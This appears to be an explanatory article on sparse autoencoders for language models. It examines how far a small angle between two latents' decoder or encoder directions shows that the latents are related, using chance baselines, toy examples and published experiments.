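# Cosine similarity between sparse autoencoder directions as evidence that latents are related

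## Latents, directions and the senses of "related"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into thousands or millions of parts that a person can interpret. Each part has directions in a high-dimensional space, so researchers can measure the angle between any two parts, usually by its cosine. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, researchers regularly take a small angle as a sign that two parts mean similar things or have similar functions.

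### From activations to latents

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each one through a stack of layers. After a given layer, the model's state at a token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in many experiments, this vector has 768 entries and can be pictured as an arrow in 768-dimensional space. Single entries seldom have a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

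An SAE replaces these entries with a dictionary of learned units called latents, usually many more of them than the activation vector has dimensions. Latent $i$ has an encoder direction $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the encoder computes the latent's activation on an activation vector $x$ as

$$h_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_i\big).$$

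The dot stands for the inner product, $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is an offset that all latents share, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The latent fires when $h_i(x)$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i h_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, while a penalty on the activations keeps most of them at zero. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and on average fewer than 300 latents fired on a token.

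In the two equations, a latent's encoder direction and bias determine whether and how strongly it fires, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction when it does. An SAE could use one vector for both, as many older autoencoders do, but Bricken and colleagues let the two differ because encoder directions that point further apart help keep similar latents from firing on each other's inputs.

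A latent is a product of this training and may not match anything the model uses. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the property of the model that the latent may capture. Most earlier papers call both "features".

In a toy case with two dimensions and no shared offset, a dictionary holds a river latent, with encoder direction (6, 1) and decoder direction (0.8, 0.6), and a lake latent, with encoder direction (1, 6) and decoder direction (0.6, 0.8). Both have a bias of −22. On the word "Danube" the model's activation vector is (4, 3). The river latent's activation is 6 × 4 + 1 × 3 − 22 = 5, and the lake latent's is 1 × 4 + 6 × 3 − 22 = 0. The reconstruction is 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), which matches the activation vector exactly. The toy corpus has three more words, including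 "Athabasca", which is the name of both a river and a lake in Canada.

| Word | Activation vector | River latent | Lake latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 |
| Baikal | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 |
| Athabasca | (3.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| the | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

### Cosine, superposition and interference

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

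$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Changing the length of either vector does not affect it. The two decoder directions above have length 1, so their cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The two encoder directions each have length √37 and their inner product is 12, so their cosine is 12/37, or about 0.32, an angle of about 71 degrees. A pair of latents therefore has two cosines, one for its decoder directions and one for its encoder directions, and they can differ widely.

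Models appear to represent more features than their activation space has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions must therefore overlap. If every feature had its own dimension, all the directions would be at right angles, and the angles between them would carry little information. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent artificial features in a layer with too few dimensions, such as five features in two dimensions. When every feature was active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, along directions that were no longer all at right angles. Researchers developed SAEs in the hope of undoing superposition, which is why an SAE's dictionary has more latents than the activation space has dimensions.

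The price of superposition is interference. Suppose feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $f_i$, and one reads it off by taking the inner product of the activation vector with $v_i$. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split such a readout into two terms:

$$\lVert v_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, f_j.$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is what other active features contribute because their directions overlap with $v_i$. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.2 and the second feature is active at strength 5, the readout of the first rises by 1 even when the first feature is absent. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove a small error like this, and Elhage and colleagues treated interference as noise for the network to filter out. Prieto and colleagues showed that interference can also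 help. They trained an autoencoder to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, and "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which often occurs alongside it. An overlap between two directions may therefore hurt or help the model, depending on which features tend to occur together.

### Five ways for two latents to be related

Suvorikova and colleagues point out that deciding whether two latents represent the same feature requires first choosing what to compare: decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the model's output or explanations in words. Encoder directions are another option. The river and lake latents are an example where this choice matters.

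The first relation is a small angle between decoder directions. For latents $j$ and $k$ whose decoder directions have length 1, Suvorikova and colleagues define

$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k,$$

which is the decoder cosine. For rivers and lakes it is 0.96. Whenever either latent fires, it pushes the reconstruction in almost the same direction as the other would.

Encoder cosine, here 0.32, compares what the latents respond to but leaves out their biases. If two latents had identical encoder directions but different biases, the one with the lower bias would fire on only some of the tokens that activate the other, or on none if its bias were low enough. In SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations, firing also depends on the competing latents. For this reason, Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, treats the alignment of a decoder direction and the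 firing of its latent as separate empirical claims.

To compare the firing itself, one has to run text through the model. The activation similarity of Suvorikova and colleagues is

$$\rho_{\mathrm{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\sum_t h_j(x_t)\,h_k(x_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t h_j(x_t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t h_k(x_t)^2}},$$

where the sums run over the tokens $t$ of a corpus and $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$. The similarity runs from 0, for latents that never fire together, to 1, for latents whose activations are proportional. In the miniature corpus only "Athabasca" activates both, so the sum of products is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The sum of squares is 25 + 6.25 = 31.25 for each latent, and the similarity is 6.25/31.25 = 0.2. A cruder measure ignores strength. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with SAEs trained on vector summaries of scientific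 abstracts, and counted how often two latents fired on the same abstract as a share of one latent's firings. On that measure the river latent shares half of its firings with the lake latent. The share also depends on which latent one starts from: a latent for the Danube alone would share all its firings with the river latent, which would share only half of its own in return. All these numbers belong to a corpus as much as to the latents. In a collection of texts about Canadian geography, rivers and lakes might look far more alike.

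Explanations are a step further from the weights. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the usual procedure. One language model reads texts on which a latent is highly active and writes a short description, and a second model tries to predict the latent's activity on new texts from that description alone. The invented pair would probably receive the descriptions "names of rivers" and "names of lakes", which most people would call related but not the same. Suvorikova and colleagues leave agreement between explanations outside their framework and give no formula for it, so a person or another model has to judge how close two descriptions are. That judgment also misses whatever the explanations miss. For example, "Athabasca" activates both latents at only half their peak, so it might never appear among the texts that the first model reads, in which case neither description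 would mention the overlap.

The last relation concerns what latents do to the output. Let $F$ be the rest of the model, from the layer in question to its scores for each possible next token (the logits). Ablating latent $j$, that is, removing its contribution from the activation vector, changes the output by

$$\Delta_j(x) = F\big(x - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F(x),$$

and the causal similarity of two latents, with $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the tokens of a corpus, is

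$$s_{\mathrm{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_k\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta_j \rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta_k \rVert^2}}.$$

Suppose the rest of the toy model uses the first coordinate as the score for "flows" and the second as the score for "shore". On "Athabasca", ablating the river latent changes the scores by (−2, −1.5), and ablating the lake latent changes them by (−1.5, −2). On each of the other words, at most one of the two latents is active, so ablating the other has no effect. The causal similarity is 6/31.25, or about 0.19.

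That value is low even though the two latents push the scores in nearly the same direction, because the formula compares effects token by token. Latents that never fire together score zero however alike their effects would be. Bricken and colleagues compared latents by their logit weights, which don't depend on when the latents fire. A latent's logit weights approximate how far a unit of its activation would raise or lower the score of every token in the vocabulary. In the toy model the logit weights are the decoder directions themselves, and their cosine is 0.96. "Similar effects" can therefore mean that two latents would do the same thing if they fired, or that they actually do the same thing on the same text, and the two meanings give very different answers here.

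### How nearness came to stand for relatedness

*Towards Monosemanticity* introduced to SAE research the idea that a small angle between two latents' directions suggests the latents are related. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on a one-layer language model and noticed that latents came in groups. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. To see whether latents in the same group had similar directions, they plotted the decoder directions of all three dictionaries together in two dimensions using UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep near neighbours near. The base64 latents formed a cluster, as did those for Arabic script, and they concluded that "similar features have small angles between their dictionary vectors." They conjectured that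 latents with related meanings have similar effects on the model and so need similar directions.

This evidence came from a map and the clusters that the researchers recognised on it. It did not include a count of how often close latents were unrelated, or of how many related latents lay far apart. Bricken and colleagues mostly relied on activations for their numerical comparisons. They matched latents between two models by the correlation of their activations over about 41 million tokens, and used the cosine between activations, not directions, to trace how broad latents split into narrow ones.

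Templeton and colleagues made the cosine between decoder directions their main measure of how close two latents are. Near a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco landmarks. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. They explored latents for immunology and inner conflict in the same way and wrote that distance in decoder space "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". The examples are striking, but they describe only three neighbourhoods in detail, out of dictionaries with millions of latents.

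In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) matched latents between SAEs of different sizes by decoder cosine. They preferred this to comparing activations because it takes less compute and captures a latent's effect on the reconstruction. They checked it against activation similarity on two GPT-2 dictionaries and found close agreement for pairs with a cosine above 0.5. Zhang and Wang now count latents with nearly identical decoder directions as redundant when they grade a dictionary.

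Decoder cosine takes much less computation than activation similarity or ablation. It needs only the SAE's weights, with no text or access to the language model, and a single matrix multiplication is enough to rank every latent in a dictionary by its closeness to a given one. Activation similarity requires a corpus large enough for rare latents to fire. Ablation takes even more computation, because Templeton and colleagues needed a separate run of the model for each active latent at each position. They often used a linear approximation first to decide which latents to ablate. Decoder cosine does not depend on the text, so it cannot reflect relations that hold in some texts but not in others.

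The definitions alone do not justify the shortcut. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity can be at opposite extremes even in an SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly. Any link between them must therefore come from how models and SAEs turn out after training, and has to be measured. The question is how much we can infer about which tokens two latents fire on, how their explanations compare and what they do to the output if we know only the cosine between their decoder directions, or between their encoder directions.

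## The cosines that chance produces

How unusual a cosine is depends on the number of dimensions. In the two-dimensional toy model, the angle between two random directions is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, so about 9% of random pairs would be at least as close as the river and lake latents, whose decoder cosine is 0.96. In a language model's activation space, which has far more dimensions, random directions would practically never be that close, and even a cosine of 0.3 would be hard to attribute to chance. One therefore has to know what angles unrelated latents form before treating an angle as evidence that two latents are related.

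### Near-orthogonality in many dimensions

If two vectors of length 1 are drawn independently from the uniform distribution on the sphere in $d$ dimensions, so that every direction is equally likely, their cosine has mean 0, variance $1/d$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors, so one can rotate the space until the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. This coordinate is distributed symmetrically around 0, so its mean is 0. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have equal means by symmetry, so each has mean $1/d$. Because the first coordinate has mean 0, the mean of its square is its variance.

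Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact probability density of a cosine $\rho$:

$$g(\rho) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big((d-1)/2\big)}\,(1-\rho^2)^{(d-3)/2}.$$

The fraction in front is a constant that makes the total probability 1. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, and every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. As the number of dimensions grows beyond three, the density falls more steeply on either side of zero. Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google on which many researchers train SAEs, has activation vectors with 2,304 entries. In that many dimensions, the density at a cosine of 0.1 is about a hundred thousand times lower than at 0. The standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.021, and about 95% of random pairs form an angle between 87.7 and 92.3 degrees.

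### The nearest of thousands of neighbours

Researchers usually look up a latent's nearest neighbour or list the closest pairs in a dictionary, rather than picking a pair at random. The largest of many random cosines is well above a typical one.

The probability that a random cosine exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$. In a dictionary of $n$ latents, the expected number of neighbours that come closer than $t$ to a given latent is therefore at most about $n\,e^{-dt^2/2}$. This number drops to 1 at

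$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}.$$

For 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.09 between a latent and its nearest neighbour. The closest pair in the dictionary has the largest of about $n^2/2$ (134 million) cosines, which raises the estimate by a factor of about √2, to 0.13.

Both figures are slightly too high because the bound exceeds the true probability. A direct calculation gives a median nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.08. For the closest pair, Cai and colleagues worked out how the largest cosine behaves as $n$ and $d$ grow. Their result includes a $\ln \ln n$ correction that the simple formula leaves out, and it gives a median of about 0.12.

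GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, a third of Gemma's 2,304, so every estimate rises by a factor of √3. The standard deviation is 0.036, a latent's nearest neighbour among 16,384 has a cosine of about 0.16, and the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.22. The size of the dictionary matters much less than the number of dimensions. In Gemma, sixteen times as many latents raise the nearest neighbour's cosine only from 0.09 to 0.10.

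Statisticians call the same effect spurious correlation. A correlation coefficient is also a cosine, and Cai and colleagues calculate that among 50 unrelated variables, each measured 30 times, a correlation as high as 0.615 can arise by chance. The chance values are lower in SAEs because the spaces have more dimensions. They still limit what a cosine can reveal, because a faint component shared by two related latents may be no larger than the cosine between one of them and an unrelated latent that happens to point in a similar direction.

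### The overlap that a dictionary cannot avoid

In a dictionary with more latents than dimensions, some overlap would remain even in the best possible arrangement. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, measure overlap by the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. The Welch bound sets its minimum:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}.$$

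The bound is 1/2 for three directions in a plane, and directions 120 degrees apart reach it. A set of directions reaches the bound only if all pairs have the same absolute cosine and the directions cover the space evenly. For 16,384 latents, the bound is 0.019 in 2,304 dimensions and 0.035 in 768.

The closest pair among random directions in Gemma's space has a cosine about six times the bound. The bound also applies to the root mean square of all the cosines, but random directions exceed it there by only about 8%, with a root mean square of 0.021. Random directions are close to optimal on average, so a careful arrangement would mainly remove the largest overlaps.

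Superposition therefore forces only very small cosines when 16,384 directions share 2,304 dimensions. When trained dictionaries contain pairs with a cosine of 0.3, the cause must be the model, the data or the training.

An experiment by Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, supports this. They took an SAE with 65,536 latents from the middle of Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with a penalty on the squared cosines between decoder directions. Overlap fell steadily as they raised the penalty from zero, so training without the penalty had not made the directions as orthogonal as they could be. They then adapted the language model to the modified SAE, and its accuracy on a test of school mathematics did not drop significantly. Because they changed the model too, the experiment does not show that directions this orthogonal could describe the original Gemma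 equally well.

### Why the uniform sphere is too lenient

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports nearest-neighbour cosines for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, these cosines are substantially higher than random directions would give. This does not show that most latents have a related neighbour, because the uniform distribution used for comparison treats all directions as equally likely. Decoder directions have to reconstruct activations, which vary far more along some directions than others and, as Zhang and Wang note, cluster around a dominant mean direction. Latents whose directions come from the same favoured part of the space will have larger cosines even if nothing else connects them.

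The effect is easy to quantify when directions come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances along its principal axes, the variance of the cosine is approximately $1/d_{\mathrm{eff}}$, where

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

is the effective dimension. With equal variances it is the ordinary dimension $d$. If 100 of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions carried half of the variance, with an even spread within each group, the effective dimension would be about 380. The estimate for a latent's nearest neighbour would then rise from 0.09 to about 0.23.

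Cai and colleagues demonstrate the same problem with a test that rejects the uniform distribution when the smallest angle in a sample is too small. They applied it to points from a five-dimensional normal distribution whose coordinates had a correlation of 0.9. The test rejected uniformity in more than 99% of simulations, although the points were drawn independently of one another. A surplus of small angles shows that the directions are not uniform, which is already expected of a trained dictionary.

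Neel Nanda's 2023 replication of Bricken and colleagues' work gives an idea of how large the effect is in a real SAE. A reader selected the latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000 and calculated the cosines between their decoder directions. The activation space had 2,048 dimensions, so the cosines between random directions would have had a variance of about 0.0005. The measured variance was 0.002, which is what random directions would give in about 500 dimensions. With 16,384 latents, the estimated cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour rises from 0.10 in 2,048 dimensions to 0.20 in 500, and the estimate for the closest pair rises from 0.14 to 0.28. A cosine of 0.2 would then be normal for a nearest neighbour, although it would seem extraordinary if the directions were assumed to be uniform on the sphere in 2,048 dimensions.

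That conclusion depends on the extra variance being spread over all the pairs. The same variance would result if 0.6% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.5 and the rest behaved like random directions in 2,048 dimensions. Those few close pairs might well be the related latents that one hopes to find. Distinguishing the two cases requires the whole distribution of cosines.

A chance baseline can also use the activations' full covariance, which describes how much they vary in every direction, instead of a single effective dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew random decoder directions either uniformly or from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance, then froze them and trained the rest of the SAE. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the SAE explained 43% of the variance in the activations with uniform directions and 57% with covariance-matched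 ones, so the matched directions are a more realistic stand-in for a trained decoder. The order reversed when they froze random encoder directions instead, with 48% explained for uniform directions and 11% for matched ones, so a good chance baseline for decoder cosines may not suit encoder cosines.

Matching the covariance can also make a baseline too strict. Suppose a model represents dates in one small region of its activation space and its training texts are full of dates. The activations will vary a lot in that region, so covariance-matched random directions will often fall there too. The baseline then predicts small angles between date latents, and part of their real relation looks like chance. This baseline is suited to testing whether two latents are closer than the layout of the activations predicts, but not whether they have anything in common.

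A pair can also be compared with other pairs in the same dictionary whose latents fire about as often. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution of cosines. Matching on frequency is useful because common latents seem to overlap more than rare ones. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation, which is related to firing frequency but not identical to it. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many neighbours with a decoder cosine above 0.7 as active latents did on average. A baseline that mixes common and rare latents would therefore make the closeness of two common ones look more surprising than it is. The disadvantages are that matching requires running text through the model and that some of the comparison pairs will themselves be related.

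The usual level of overlap also depends on how the SAE was trained. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 orthogonal features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs on it with different values of L0, the average number of latents active on an input. The mean absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest when L0 was 11. At other values, the latents mixed in parts of other features, and the overlap grew. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. If so, two SAEs for the same model can differ in their background overlap, and a fixed cosine cutoff will be stricter in one than in the other.

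Groups of latents need their own baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the subspaces spanned by clusters of decoder directions in SAEs trained from different random starts. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement is 0.68 in GPT-2 and 0.36 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Random subspaces of the same sizes would score 0.59 and 0.04, so Qwen's score, though lower, is much further above chance.

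### Clear explanations from nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues examined whether the usual tests of SAE quality can distinguish a learned dictionary from a partly random one. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions, using dictionaries of 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B. In the "frozen decoder" version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, they could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder directions stayed random while the decoder and the thresholds for firing were learned.

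To measure interpretability, they scored the explanations of 200 latents in each dictionary. A language model had to judge from the explanation alone which of 100 sequences activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. For BatchTopK, a type of SAE that keeps only the largest activations in a batch of tokens, the trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen dictionary, whose decoder directions were close to random, therefore nearly matched ordinary training, while the dictionary with random encoder directions did not.

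The other tests measured reconstruction, how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment (probing), and whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject while leaving others intact (editing). The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 were as follows.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
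| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The word "match" in the paper's abstract is too strong, though some of the scores are close. Across two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

The interpretability result matters most for interpreting angles. The bound used earlier for nearest neighbours implies that the chance of any of the 73,728 random starting directions reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 1 in 10<sup>315</sup>. Yet the soft-frozen latents received good explanations, so a clear explanation is weak evidence that a latent's decoder direction is the direction of a feature in the model. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have confirmed it,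 that the encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a large stock of nearly random directions. If a latent's direction is partly due to its random starting point, its angle to every other latent is too.

The angles in a soft-frozen dictionary can still be meaningful, because a latent can move considerably while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. The river latent's decoder direction, (0.8, 0.6), has a cosine of exactly 0.8 with the first axis, and the lake latent's, (0.6, 0.8), has the same cosine with the second. The axes are at right angles, yet the two latents have a cosine of 0.96. Training could therefore bring two latents with unrelated starting directions very close together while staying within the 0.8 limit.

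A fully frozen decoder keeps its initial directions throughout training. If those directions are uniformly random, even the closest pair among 73,728 latents has a cosine of only about 0.14. Two latents with almost the same explanation would still be nearly orthogonal, so a large angle in such a dictionary is not evidence of whether latents are related. In trained dictionaries, Zhang and Wang found that latents with closer decoder directions tend to have more similar explanations. Korznikov and colleagues did not test whether that also holds in their restricted versions. Such a test would show how much of the link depends on learned directions.

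### Beyond chance but still small

A cosine can be much larger than chance would produce and still be too small to matter, even if the baseline for chance is exactly right. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine $c$, the first is the sum of a part along the second, with squared length $c^2$, and a part at right angles to it, with squared length $1 - c^2$. At a cosine of 0.2, only 4% of the first vector's squared length lies along the second. Yet in 2,304 dimensions, 0.2 is almost ten standard deviations from zero, and a uniform random dictionary of 16,384 latents would almost certainly contain no pair with a cosine that large.

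At a cosine of 0.2, the best multiple of one latent's direction captures only 4% of the squared length of the other's contribution to the reconstruction, so the latents are far from duplicates. But interference grows with the cosine rather than its square, so this cosine could still push a weakly active latent over its threshold.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives an example from GPT-2 in which a latent in a dictionary of 1,536 had a cosine of only about 0.3 with its nearest match in a dictionary of 768. Random directions would give about 0.13, so the match was well above chance, but the two directions shared only 9% of their squared length. The paper treats such latents as new because the smaller dictionary reconstructed activations considerably worse on the inputs where they fired. This was also true on average for 657 latents without a close match. Zhang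 and Wang set their main threshold for redundancy at 0.7, where about half of the squared length is shared.

A cosine can be very large and far above chance without reflecting any shared function. In some of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* examines these pairs in one dictionary of about 262,000 latents, where the estimated cosine for a chance neighbour is 0.10. In every pair the neighbour was dead, meaning that it did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters. The paper tentatively suggests that training first placed several latents close together to cover a continuous range of directions, then shut some of them down to reduce the number of active latents. A latent that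 never fires has no meaning or effect to share, so the high cosine would instead reflect how the dictionary was trained.

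## Where small angles between latents come from

A decoder cosine well above chance can come from the language model or from the SAE. The model may represent two features along similar directions, and an accurate SAE then reproduces the angle between them. Or the model's features may be at right angles, but SAE training combines parts of them, so the latents end up close together. The latents can be related in both cases, but "related" may mean that they share a meaning, that they occur in the same texts, or only that both contain a trace of a third feature.

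### Interference as noise

In the older account, which goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a small angle between two features causes interference and has no benefit. Elhage and colleagues mainly studied artificial features that were rarely active and independent of one another, so one feature's activity doesn't help predict another's, and any overlap between their directions only adds noise. Training therefore spreads the directions out. Negative overlap does the least harm because the ReLU removes the interference, and small networks often arrange features in opposite pairs (cosine −1) or in threes at 120 degrees (cosine −0.5).

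If language models followed this pattern, large positive cosines would be rare, and the few that occurred would be unrelated to meaning. This is hard to reconcile with the clusters of related latents that Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues found. Prieto and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the assumption that features are independent, which is false for almost all real text.

### Correlated features that share a direction

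Their argument concerns an autoencoder that compresses a list of feature values $f$ into $m$ numbers and then reconstructs the list. It uses the same vector $w_i$ to write feature $i$ and to read it back. The reconstruction is therefore the sum of signal and interference given earlier, with a bias added and a ReLU applied:

$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

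When features are independent, only the signal helps reconstruct each feature, so each $w_i$ needs a length of about 1. Interference between correlated features can also contribute to the reconstruction, so their $w_i$ can be shorter.

The extreme case is a pair of words that always occur together, stored in a single dimension. If both vectors equal 1/√2, then when the words are present, the signal for each is 1/2 and the interference from the other is also 1/2, so each value is reconstructed as 1. Either word alone would be reconstructed as 1/2, but that input never occurs. The two directions therefore have a cosine of 1, and their overlap causes no error. More generally, a linear autoencoder with $m$ hidden dimensions can perfectly reconstruct data that vary in no more than $m$ dimensions. The interference on feature $i$ then equals $(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2) f_i$, which is the missing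 part of the signal. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Real text fits into a few dimensions only approximately, so some harmful interference remains for the bias and the ReLU to remove.

Constructive interference also lets a network use smaller weights. If a network stores 10,000 features as vectors of length 1, their squared lengths add up to 10,000. For the best linear projection of the same features onto 200 dimensions, the total is 200. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the size of the weights, therefore favours overlap between correlated features.

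To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues built a bag-of-words experiment from Wikipedia text. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after dropping very common ones such as prepositions, joined every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into one passage, and recorded only which words occurred in it. This gave about 1.6 million training passages. Each feature was a known word, so they could examine its direction without first finding it with an SAE.

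When the compressed layer had 200 dimensions, a UMAP map of the word directions showed distinct clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay. The text was the same each time, so the angle between two words depended on the number of dimensions and the training penalty as well as on how the words were related. Groups of words also lost their small angles at different layer sizes. As the layer grew, the twelve months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped.

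Comparing words in and out of context shows that the overlap is useful, which the clusters alone do not prove. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in a passage, but did much better in real passages. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive. Similarly, "December" alone supports "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled out, so a list of months did not produce a false "Christmas".

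These small angles come from co-occurrence. The surnames of the band's members are close to "Beatles" because they appear in the same passages, although they are not synonyms. If language models arrange features for the same reason, a small angle between two latents is evidence that their features occur together in text. That the features are also similar in meaning is a further inference, which will often but not always be right. It is less certain that language models do arrange features this way, because the autoencoder was not predicting the next word and used a single direction to both read and write each feature. SAEs have separate reading and writing directions, which change how much a given overlap matters, and Prieto and colleagues leave that case to future work.

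They also found geometry that no correlation could explain. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one large American city to another, and each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. The network still represented each city's coordinates, and a linear readout located cities that it had not been fitted on with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that carried the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. Cities close together on the map therefore have similar representations in these directions. This similarity reflects a real relation, because the network needs the coordinates for its task, but it does not come from firing together.

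### Incidental and structural interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features might share dimensions. Interference is incidental when the features are unrelated and rarely occur together, so a model can save space by reusing dimensions. The paper's example is marine biology and abstract algebra. It is structural when the shared dimensions reflect a relation between the features, as with the days of the week, whose cyclic order a model may need to represent.

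This is compatible with the bag-of-words results, although one account has features sharing space when they never occur together and the other when they often do. Overlap between features that rarely co-occur does little harm because they seldom interfere with each other, and overlap between features that often co-occur can be helpful. The sign of the cosine partly distinguishes the two cases. In an autoencoder with a ReLU, a positive overlap between two features that never occur together risks a false positive whenever one of them is active, while a negative overlap does not. Large positive cosines are therefore more likely to come from correlated features than from incidental overlap, at least in networks of this simple type.

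However, structurally related latents do not always have a small angle between them. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate their method with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The cosines are −0.5 within the first group, −1 within the second, and 0 between the groups. A search for latents with high decoder cosines would find none of these relations, even though only the related pairs have nonzero cosines.

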